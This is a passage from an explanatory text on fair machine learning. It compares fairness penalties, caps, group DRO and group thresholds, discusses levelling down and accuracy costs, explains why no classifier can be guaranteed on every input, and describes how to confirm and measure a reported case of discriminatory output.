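If this correlation is zero, acceptable items from both groups have the same average score. That tends to make the false positive rates more similar but doesn't guarantee that they are equal, because two groups with the same average can still have different shares of items scoring above the threshold.

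The original linear model had a false positive rate 2.62 times as high for one group ("Group 1") as for everyone else. Switching to a small neural network cut this ratio to 1.44, and adding the fairness penalty cut it to 1.05, so most of the improvement came from the better model. Beutel and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the first network's internal values, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. This brought the ratio down to 1.04, but training was unstable.

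The results for a second group were less encouraging. With a penalty for each group, the ratio for Group 2 fell from 1.76 in the original model to 1.11, but the penalty did not lower Group 2's own false positive rate. The gap narrowed because more people outside the group were wrongly flagged.

### Capping a disparity

Instead of putting a price on the disparity, a programmer can set a limit ε:

minimise *L*(*f*) subject to *D*(*f*) ≤ ε

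A cap of five percentage points rules out using the uneven rule alone, because its gap is 25 points. But the programmer can mix the two rules. A classifier that randomly picks a rule for each person, with an 80% chance of the even rule and a 20% chance of the uneven one, has a gap of five points and makes 79 mistakes on average, one fewer than the even rule alone.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) introduced a widely used method that produces this kind of mixture:

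1. Train a classifier with ordinary software, giving each example a cost for a wrong answer.
2. Measure how far the classifier exceeds each limit.
3. Raise the weight on the limits it exceeds most, which changes the costs of the examples.
4. Train again, and repeat until the mixture of all the classifiers so far meets the limits.

The result is a randomised classifier, so two identical applicants can get different answers. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on such methods, the difference between two groups in one common implementation can be up to twice the bound that the user enters, so a bound of 0.05 may allow a gap of ten percentage points. Meeting a limit on the training data also does not guarantee meeting it on new people. One hiring vendor constrained its models, and they still showed adverse impact.

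### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently fares worst:

minimise the largest of *L*_A(*f*), *L*_B(*f*), …

The worst group's loss is 0.30 under the uneven rule and 0.08 under the even rule, so this method picks the even rule without any λ. It also protects against changes in the mix of groups, because no mix can have a higher average loss than the worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients are grouped by which tests they have had. The ordinary average weights each group by how often doctors ordered those tests, so the weights shift when doctors' habits change.

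The software starts with a weight for each group. At every step it computes each group's average loss, raises the weights of the groups with larger losses, and adjusts the model to lower the weighted total. Over many steps, the weight moves to the groups on which the model performs badly.

This can fail completely with large neural networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. A network trained with Group DRO also got 41.1% in the worst group. Both networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so every group's training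 loss was close to zero and Group DRO had nothing to correct.

The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data so closely. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, accuracy in the worst group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training. Overall accuracy was 91.8% with group DRO and 94.6% with ordinary training.

### Setting thresholds by group

The last method leaves the model as it is. A person in group *g* gets a "yes" if their score is at least *t*_*g*, and the programmer chooses the thresholds after training:

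choose *t*_A and *t*_B to minimise the loss, subject to
|FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ *r* and |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ *r*

FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate), and *r* is the largest gap allowed. The programmer runs the model on held-out data, calculates both rates for each group at every threshold, and searches for the combination of thresholds with the lowest loss that stays within *r*. When the classifier is in use, it looks up the person's group and applies that group's threshold.

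Exact equality (*r* = 0) often requires a lottery. In the previous section's court example, the high-risk defendants in group A all had a score of 0.8. No threshold can separate them, so the court would have to choose among them by lottery to lower the group's false positive rate to group B's level. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a gap of five percentage points makes the lottery unnecessary.

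### Which methods hold up

Because thresholds are simple, many researchers assumed that changing the training would work better. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* reported that its method matched or beat all the others it tested, including thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that such comparisons are often unfair, because the methods start from models of different quality or allow different amounts of disparity.

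To correct for this, they reset each constrained model's group thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They trained 11,000 models on census data and a medical survey. In every test, they took the single model with the most accurate scores and set group thresholds at each level of strictness. This matched or beat every other model, whatever its training method. It was also faster, because the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the model it started from.

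This is strong evidence for tabular data, meaning rows of recorded facts such as age, income and education. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

More recent comparisons mostly support thresholds but show that they are easy to misuse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a popular threshold tool to models for lending, criminal justice, health care and other uses. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below five points.

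The five failures at the high end came from mistakes that a careful user can avoid. In four, the tool's results depended on tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. In the fifth, Narla first set the thresholds on the model's training records, which the model had almost memorised, and the gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds set on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.7.

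*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared repairs using artificial data generated under differential privacy, which limits what a dataset reveals about any one person. Adjustments made after training, such as changing thresholds, again balanced accuracy and equality better than changes to the data or the training, at least when equality was measured by gaps in selection rates and true positive rates.

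The evidence for worst-group training is more mixed. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) found that ordinary training had moderate average accuracy but was almost always wrong about some minority groups, and that group DRO fixed this only partly. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study of a simpler relative of group DRO that gives more weight to under-represented examples. On most real datasets, this method did no better than carefully tuned ordinary training.

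For tabular data, then, a sensible starting point is to train the most accurate model available and use held-out data to set a separate threshold for each group. Penalties, caps and worst-group training are still useful when nobody knows a person's group at the time of the decision, as in Google's case, or when the law forbids using it.

### Choices that a default loss cannot make

Someone first has to pick a criterion. The previous section showed that calibration usually conflicts with equal error rates. Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too, as del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

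difference in selection rates = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR)

When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates are equal only if their base rates are equal or the classifier selects actual negatives as often as actual positives, which makes it useless. For a comment filter with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, base rates of 33% and 20% lead to selection rates of 33% and 24%.

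If groups must be selected at equal rates, the best decision rule is a minimum score for each group. But if the people selected from each group must be equally likely to succeed, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the best rule for one group can be a *maximum* score. The decision maker then rejects that group's strongest candidates to lower its success rate to the other group's.

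The choice of groups matters just as much. In Google's experiment, penalising discrimination against Group 1 hardly helped Group 2, whose ratio moved from 1.37 to 1.31. Programmers could add every combination of race, sex and age, but many of these groups would be too small to measure reliably. In Narla's COMPAS data, one model's largest gap in error rates between groups was 100 percentage points with the tiny groups included and about 30 without them.

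The methods also need group data at different times:

| Method | What the programmer sets | When it needs each person's group |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The weight λ | During training |
| Cap | The limit ε | During training |
| Group DRO | How closely the model may fit the data | During training |
| Group thresholds | The allowed gap *r* | When setting thresholds and at every decision |

Many organisations don't have people's demographic details. Google used details volunteered by a small number of users, which were enough for training and testing but not for decisions about everyone else. Volunteers may also differ from other members of their group. Some researchers use software to estimate the groups from the data, as in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), but these may not match the groups that discrimination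 law protects.

Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce discrimination. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) recommends penalties because the penalty weight λ makes this decision explicit and lets people adjust it gradually. No formula gives the right λ, which depends on how much harm the classifier's errors cause. A tumour detector that misses a tumour and a comment filter that raises a false alarm justify different trade-offs.

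Finally, the method has to be lawful. Group thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex, which may itself be illegal discrimination.

### Equality by making people worse off

Suppose a programmer finds a third rule that gets 2% of group A and 7% of group B wrong. It makes 25 mistakes, compared with 80 for the even rule. But the gap between its error rates is five percentage points, so its score with the penalty is 0.025 + 0.05λ. If λ is above 1.1, training selects the even rule, although that rule has a higher error rate in both groups. A cap of zero has the same effect. Group DRO selects the third rule, because its worst-group error rate is 7%, compared with 8% for the even rule.

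Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods encourage it. They imagine a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can reclassify uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The hospital would then miss more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patient.

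Software tends to do this because a criterion such as equal error rates requires two numbers to match without setting how good they should be. The software picks the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is usually to change the least certain decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Reports that give only the gap do not show that one group is worse off. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, the better-off group did worse with both toolkits, though they acknowledge that this alone does not show whether the loss was avoidable.

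One reply is that most methods do help the worse-off group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on tabular data, in 256 combinations of method and task. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1% of cases and fell in 3.1%, while the advantaged group's fell in 52.0%. The paper calls this zero-sum and contrasts it with earlier studies of images and text, where some methods made results worse for every group.

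Whether a zero-sum pattern is objectionable depends on what the classifier is used to allocate. If an employer has ten jobs, hiring more women means hiring fewer men, but diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified for scarce goods, or as a temporary protest. In one such protest, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's ban on same-sex marriage was in dispute.

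Levelling down happens in practice. In one of Narla's lending models, the tool originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the rates were nearly equal, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% defaulted. Part of the rise came from a change in how the tool measured accuracy. Even so, a report that gave only the ratio would have made the adjustment look successful. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem in a system that Meta built under a legal settlement. The system reduced the measured disparities in who saw ads for opportunities such as housing, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw those ads.

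Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead of limiting the gap:

minimise *L*(*f*) subject to TPR_*g* ≥ *m* for every group *g*

Making the better-off group worse off does not help meet this condition. In a test on census income data, women's selection rate was raised to match men's without lowering the men's rate, and accuracy fell more than under ordinary equalisation. When the women's rate was raised only to the level ordinary equalisation would have reached, accuracy fell less, but a gap remained between the two rates.

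Chen and colleagues got a similar result by applying their best method to the disadvantaged group alone. That group gained, the advantaged group kept its benefits, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The overall selection rate was only one percentage point higher on average, though a bank with a fixed budget would still need more money for the extra loans.

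The objection is a convincing reason not to use the gap as the only target, but it does not rule out fairness methods. Anyone who uses one should report each group's rates before and after, because the gap alone does not show which groups gained or lost.

### The cost in accuracy

Another common objection is that fairness reduces accuracy. In one sense, this is true on the training data. A constraint can only rule out some models, so the best model that meets it can never have a lower loss than the best model overall.

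The amount of accuracy lost varies greatly, though. Narla used three kinds of model to predict who would pass the bar exam, and the threshold tool removed 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates for each. One model lost 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the other two lost about 15 and 16.

A constraint can even improve accuracy on people outside the training data. Cruz and Hardt found that some models trained with fairness methods did better on test data than ordinary models of the same type. On three of their five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores of any model. They suggest that the extra computation may explain some of the improvement, and cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels.

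Cofone's (2025) more basic reply, in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, is that accuracy measured against biased labels is itself biased. In the previous section's example, annotators wrongly marked 30 of 100 harmless dialect comments as toxic. A filter that flags exactly those 30 has a measured accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 70%. A filter that flags none of the 100 has a measured accuracy of 70% but a true accuracy of 100%. If a cap on the gap in selection rates pushes training toward the second filter, true accuracy rises even though measured accuracy falls.

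This argument is sound as a case against a *general* trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier can be made fair without losing accuracy. If the labels are correct and the base rates differ between groups, forcing equal selection rates causes errors. Cofone also argues that criteria such as equal error rates cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined in terms of it. That argument is weaker, because error rates can be equal but high, as they are under the even rule.

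The programmer needs evidence about the labels from outside the dataset before accepting or dismissing a loss of accuracy, and also before accepting an apparent success in removing discrimination. Narla describes a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues rebalanced hiring data until the usual measures showed near-equality. When they checked against data from experiments designed to detect discrimination by employers, a disparity of about 10% remained.

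## Why no model can be guaranteed on every input

Penalties, caps and group thresholds control rates across many decisions, but not what a classifier does with one particular photo or comment. A developer can guarantee that a photo app never shows the tag "gorilla" by deleting that tag from the possible outputs, and can limit the app's average error rate. But nobody can guarantee that a useful classifier will give an acceptable output for every possible photo.

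The claim applies only to useful models, because an app that never tags anything will never apply an insulting tag. Several separate arguments support the claim, and some rule out more than others.

### Bounds on average error

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well models do on new data, provides guarantees about averages. Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on *n* examples that played no part in training, drawn at random from the population that the classifier will serve. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

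true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

If the classifier gets 3% of 10,000 test examples wrong and the developer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 4.2%. If the developer also used those examples to pick the best of 1,000 models, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ) and the margin grows to 2.2 points. Bounds based on the training examples have a similar form, with a margin that depends on how many different models training could have produced.

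A model with an average error rate of 4.2% can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 4% of the population. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a milder example, in which a method with an advertised error rate of 5% is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Both men and women could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

The bound also stops applying when the population changes, for example because commenters adopt new slang or the app launches in another country. *COFT* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce bias in language models, warns users not to mistake its statistical guarantees for total immunity, especially after such a change.

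### What clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests of a photo tagger for degrading tags and finds none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to 30,000 degrading tags in a billion photos. Lowering that to one tag would take 3 billion clean tests.

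The bound is weaker for a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 test photos show people from a minority. The bound for them is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If they also appear in 1% of the billion photos, all 30,000 failures could fall on their 10 million photos.

Testers cannot try every possible input. A credit form with 20 fields can describe more than 435 trillion different applicants, according to *FairQuant* (2024), which presents a tool for checking small networks. Testers can search for failures instead of sampling at random, and they often find some. But if a search finds none, the 3/*n* bound does not apply, because the tests were not random draws.

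This argument concerns only what tests can show. A tagger that passes 100,000 tests may really be flawless, but the tests cannot prove it.

### Guarantees for each individual input

Conformal prediction attaches guarantees to a model's outputs. The classifier gives a set of labels instead of just one, and the developer uses held-out examples to make the sets large enough to contain the correct label, for example, 95% of the time. It assumes almost nothing about the data except that the held-out examples and the new ones come from the same source.

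The 95% is again an average. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

A patient would rather have a prediction with a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their features. Vovk proved that a method which assumes nothing more about the data can guarantee this only by giving nearly useless answers. For a photo tagger, the proof works like this:

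1. Suppose that, for some range of photos, the tagger's sets leave out "person" more than 5% of the time.
2. Narrow the range until such photos are so rare that the training data almost certainly contain none of them.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical except that every photo in this narrow range shows a person.
4. The training data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the tagger would still leave out "person" more than 5% of the time.
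5. In the second world, each of these omissions is an error, so the guarantee fails.

To keep the guarantee in every possible world, the tagger must include each tag, such as "person", at least 95% of the time for almost every photo. With 1,000 tags, its sets must therefore contain at least 950 tags on average. A comment filter with two labels would have to give at least 1.9 labels on average, so it would nearly always answer "toxic or not toxic".

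Strictly, the theorem covers only inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly. Photos almost never repeat, but a form with five yes-or-no questions has just 32 possible sets of answers, so a developer can look up what happened to earlier people who gave the same ones.

Developers can also avoid the theorem's limits by making further assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar labels. Some of these assumptions allow useful guarantees for individuals, but the guarantees are only as reliable as the assumptions, which nobody can check for kinds of photo missing from the data.

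Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve: 95% accuracy for *every* group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however defined. A crude way to achieve this is to predict ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell on one tenth of the population, that tenth would have an error rate of only 5%. They proved that no method can achieve the guarantee with meaningfully narrower ranges. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is 43% wider than a 95% range. To cover groups as small as 1% of the population, the range has to be 78% wider than a 95% range.

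Nobody has fully overcome these limits. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves again, by a different method, that useful individual guarantees are impossible. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists partial workarounds, such as guarantees for particular groups.

A developer can guarantee a model's error rate for groups chosen in advance by calibrating its prediction sets separately on each group's held-out examples. Vovk tried this on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%, using spam and ordinary email as the two groups. With a single calibration, the filter was wrong on 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate calibration, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical category.

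### Combinations of traits

That advice is hard to follow when people belong to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If groups can be defined without specifying every trait, as "Black women" doesn't specify age, the number rises to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A test set of 100,000 people contains about 98 people per full combination on average, and far fewer for the rare ones. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on 98 people from a group, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for that group is about 3%.

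Checking each trait separately is not enough. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that says yes only to Black men and white women. If the four combinations are equally common, its selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

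The classifier passes a check by race and a check by sex, although it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

Real classifiers have milder versions of this problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues, who found that common fairness methods often met their targets for single traits but left substantial disparities for combinations of traits.

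Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a learning problem that no known fast method always solves, though ordinary software often does well in practice. To look for unequal false positive rates, they take the people whose true label is "no" and train a second model, the auditor, to predict from protected traits alone which of them the classifier marks "yes". If it succeeds, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual false positive rate. The developer then adds a penalty for that group, retrains the classifier and repeats the audit.

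One test of the method used data about 1,994 US communities, with 18 traits that mostly described racial make-up. The task was to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. Always answering "low" would have been wrong 30% of the time. The method produced a range of classifiers, from one with 12% error and some remaining disparity to one with 21% error and no disparity that the auditor could find.

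As with calibration, no imperfect classifier can do well for every possible group, so someone has to decide which traits to combine into groups. The auditor can then search a very large number of groups, but it cannot find discrimination based on an unrecorded trait.

### Disagreement about what is acceptable

The arguments so far depend on each input having a right answer, but people disagree about the right answer for some inputs. For example, when a comment contains a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed, some readers want the comment left up and others want it removed. The site has to either keep it or remove it, so somebody will find the result unacceptable. Annotators also disagree about such comments, and more data or better training would not resolve the disagreement.

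This argument applies only to contested cases. People disagree about reclaimed slurs, but hardly anyone would defend tagging a portrait of someone's grandmother as "dog".

### What developers can guarantee

The strongest and simplest guarantee comes from filtering the tagger's output. If the app's code deletes the tag "gorilla", users never see that tag, whatever they photograph. This holds regardless of the model or the data. But the filter removes only the tags listed in it, so "ape" would have to be added separately, and it doesn't make the model any better at recognising the person it mislabelled.

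A developer can also use formal verification to prove that a particular network has a stated property for every input in a given range. In work on discrimination, the property is usually individual fairness, which means that changing only a person's protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the output. Some versions also allow small changes to the other features.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate a common technique with a tiny network. One input, *x*₁, is a protected attribute between 0 and 8. The other, *x*₂, is an ordinary feature between −1 and 1. The network calculates

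*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + 6*x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − 6*x*₂)
*y* = 1 − 0.1*h*₁ − 0.1*h*₂

and answers "yes" if *y* is at least 0. Both sums lie between −6 and 14, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 14, and *y* lies between −1.8 and 1. If this whole range were on one side of zero, everyone would get the same answer, and the calculation would be a proof of fairness. Here it isn't, and the network really is unfair. With *x*₂ = 0, a person with *x*₁ = 4 gets a "yes" (*y* = 0.2) and a person with *x*₁ = 8 gets a "no" (*y* = −0.6).

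The technique can also fail to prove something true. If the constant in the last line were 2 instead of 1, *y* would never fall below 0.4, so everyone would get a "yes". But the calculated range for *y* would be −0.8 to 2, because the technique does not account for *h*₁ and *h*₂ never both being 14. Verification tools reduce this problem by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges and checking each one.

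So far, such proofs work only for small networks. The largest of the 32 networks in *FairQuant* had 10,000 hidden neurons, the units between the input and the output, but only six input features. In under two minutes, the tool certified 97.6% of the possible inputs as fair and proved that the other 2.4% were unfair. The number of features matters as much as the number of neurons. On a census task with 13 features, the tool left 81% of the possible inputs undecided for a network with only 128 hidden neurons. It found at least one unfair pair of inputs in every network it checked. *NNV3* (2026), a more recent toolkit, certified 87% to 89% of the people it checked on two census networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons.

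Text is harder still, because there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, trained small language models to predict income from a written description of a person, then tried to prove for 50 sentences that swapping gendered words would not change the prediction. They succeeded for 90% of the sentences with a model of eight transformer blocks (the repeated units of a language model), but for only 12% with ten blocks. The larger model may be less fair, or just harder to check. They left out BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, because verifying it was intractable.

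Proofs about overall rates can handle larger networks. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that took under six minutes to prove a fairness score for a network with 47 million parameters, but such a score does not guarantee that any individual output is fair.

Other researchers build the property in or repair a network that lacks it. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) starts from a network that a verification tool has proved fair and designs the training steps to keep it fair. Its networks had 124 hidden neurons. On law school data, changing the recorded sex left the output unchanged for all test applicants, compared with 26% after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost identical. The argument that the training steps preserve fairness relies on averages and on the steps being small, so it is less conclusive than checking the finished network.

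Ma and colleagues repair an existing network by making the smallest changes to its last layer that provably give each of 100 chosen people the same output as anyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute. Across nine tests, the share of people in the full dataset whose output depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.4% on average. The remaining 0.4% are people the proof does not cover, because it applies only to the chosen 100 and their counterparts.

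A more basic weakness is that the proved property may have little to do with discrimination. A developer can satisfy the simplest form of individual fairness by deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, which leaves the proxies and the biased labels in place. A badly chosen property can even protect a discriminatory pattern. Chen, Ladner and colleagues also certified a toxicity filter by proving that its output stayed the same when similar toxic terms replaced one another. Their examples of toxic terms include "gay", with a common swear word close to it. A filter could meet that standard by treating "gay" as a swear word, the same error that Dixon and colleagues found in early versions of Perspective.

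Finally, a classifier can abstain and pass the case to a human. Conformal prediction provides a rule for when to do this. Suppose a site has 999 harmless comments with reliable labels and wants to flag at most 1% of harmless comments. It flags a new comment only if the comment scores higher than the tenth-highest of the 999. Vovk proves that this keeps the average false positive rate at or below 1%, as long as new comments resemble the old ones. The site can use a similar rule to decide which comments are safe to publish, and a moderator reads those that meet neither rule. With enough examples from each group, the site can set separate cut-offs for each and give every group the same guarantee.

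Abstention helps less against confident mistakes. If the tagger gives a portrait a score of 0.99 for "dog", it will probably not abstain. Abstention can also create a new disparity, because a group whose comments go to a moderator more often waits longer to see them published.

### Foreseeable failures

The arguments above rule out only a guarantee for *all* inputs, including kinds that no one has thought of. Developers can still deal with a failure that someone has already described, so the lack of a guarantee does not excuse them from blame when it happens again. Since Google's "gorillas" mistake in 2015, anyone releasing a photo tagger has had reason to test for animal tags on portraits of Black people, and to block those tags.

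Developers can also do a lot about these limits. In the earlier example, 1,000 clean tests on photos of a minority left a possible failure rate of up to 0.3%. Another 29,000 clean tests would reduce that limit to 0.01%. Searching combinations of traits is hard in theory, but Kearns and colleagues used simple, fast regression for their auditor. Because even 100,000 clean tests are compatible with 30,000 degrading tags, developers should expect complaints and give users a way to make them.

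The lack of a guarantee is a more convincing excuse when a failure is truly new, and it is then fairer to judge the developer by how quickly they fixed it. But if even one failure of a certain kind would be intolerable, the lack of a guarantee is a reason to remove that output, or not to use a classifier for the task.

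## Confirming and measuring a reported case

A complaint about a classifier usually concerns one output, such as a tag on a photo, a deleted comment or a rejected job application. Whoever handles it has to find out whether the classifier produced that output, whether it does the same with similar inputs, and whether it treats one group worse overall. Evidence about the original output is the easiest to lose, so it comes first.

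### Saving the input and repeating the output

The handler should save the exact input before anyone changes the model or deletes the logs. For a photo, this is the original file, because a screenshot has different pixels and may get a different tag. For a comment, it is the full text, including spelling mistakes and emoji. The record should also include the output, the score, the threshold, the time and the model version. Without the version, a company that updates its model every week may test a model that never processed the complainant's photo.

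Software often alters an input before the model receives it, so it is worth saving the altered version as well as the original. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes an example at pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. If a player had no result for part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median result of all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so the model relied on more filled-in values for them. The auditors concluded that this made no substantial difference to the company's bias tests, which they could check only because they had the players' data from before the gaps were filled.

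The next step is to run the saved input through the saved model several times. Many classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, but some do not. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. If an output appears in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time, so failing to reproduce it does not show that the complainant is wrong. A log entry with the original output can confirm the complaint by itself.

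Once the handler has confirmed that the app tagged a woman's portrait as "dog", a tester can gauge how widespread the failure is by cropping the picture, changing its brightness and trying other portraits of the same woman. If the tag disappears after a tiny change, the failure may be narrow, but if most of her portraits get the tag, many other people's probably do too. To find out whether race matters, the tester needs to compare portraits of Black and white people with similar poses, lighting and picture quality.

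### Swapping identity words

In text, a tester can change the group a sentence mentions and keep everything else the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that a toxicity filter scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Since the sentences differ in only one word, that word caused the difference. The sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

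To measure this over many comments, they swapped each identity word for others on a list and averaged the changes in score:

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all swapped versions *x*′ of the comment *x*

The average gap was 0.14 on short, harmless comments from a real forum and 0.24 on toxic ones. The gap on toxic comments is harder to interpret because some pairs *should* get different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues therefore focused on harmless comments, although some pairs there raise the same problem, such as "black power" and "white power".

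Swapping one word can also produce nonsense. "A straight line" becomes "a gay line", and changing "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church" means also changing "church" to "temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) therefore proposes swapping several words at once. Some testers instead write simple phrase templates in which every swap makes sense.

A filter can pass a swap test and still be bad. Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word on their list with the same marker. The sentences about gay and straight people then both scored 0.61, so the gap was zero, but a site that flags scores above 0.5 would flag both. The test also misses discrimination that does not depend on identity words, such as harsher scores for text in a particular dialect.

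A swap test does not show whether error rates are equal. Suppose real comments mention group A only when discussing sport and group B only when discussing religion. A filter that ignores identity words will pass every swap, but if it flags harmless comments about religion, group B will have the higher false positive rate. Another filter might judge all the real comments correctly, and so have equal error rates, yet fail when a comment about sport mentions group B. A thorough investigation therefore needs both a swap test and a comparison of error rates.

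*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies the same idea to job applications. The test sets a candidate's protected attributes and known proxies to the values of the favoured group, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Barach tried it on census records, with high income standing in for success. Reviewers who checked only the 5% of decisions the test ranked highest would have found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% if they had chosen cases by group.

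That makes the test useful for deciding which cases a human should read first. But "harmed" here means only that changing the attributes would have reversed a rejection, and the test cannot detect a proxy that is missing from the list. Even after Barach corrected the flagged decisions, selection rates remained unequal, because features that seemed to measure merit also carried information about group membership.

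### The impact ratio and the z-test

An investigator can't run a swap test on a screening game, because players never enter a name or race that could be swapped. Instead, the investigator has to compare how often the classifier selects people from each group.

In US hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against employment discrimination. Under its guidance, a group suffers adverse impact if its ratio is below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule) and the difference in selection rates is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance.

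The standard check for significance is a two-sample z-test. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the selection rates of the two groups, *n*_A and *n*_B the numbers of applicants, and *s* the selection rate of both groups combined:

*z* = (*s*_A − *s*_B) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B))

The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the groups had the same true rate. Differences at least 1.96 times this size, in either direction, occur by chance about 5% of the time, so 1.96 is the usual cut-off.

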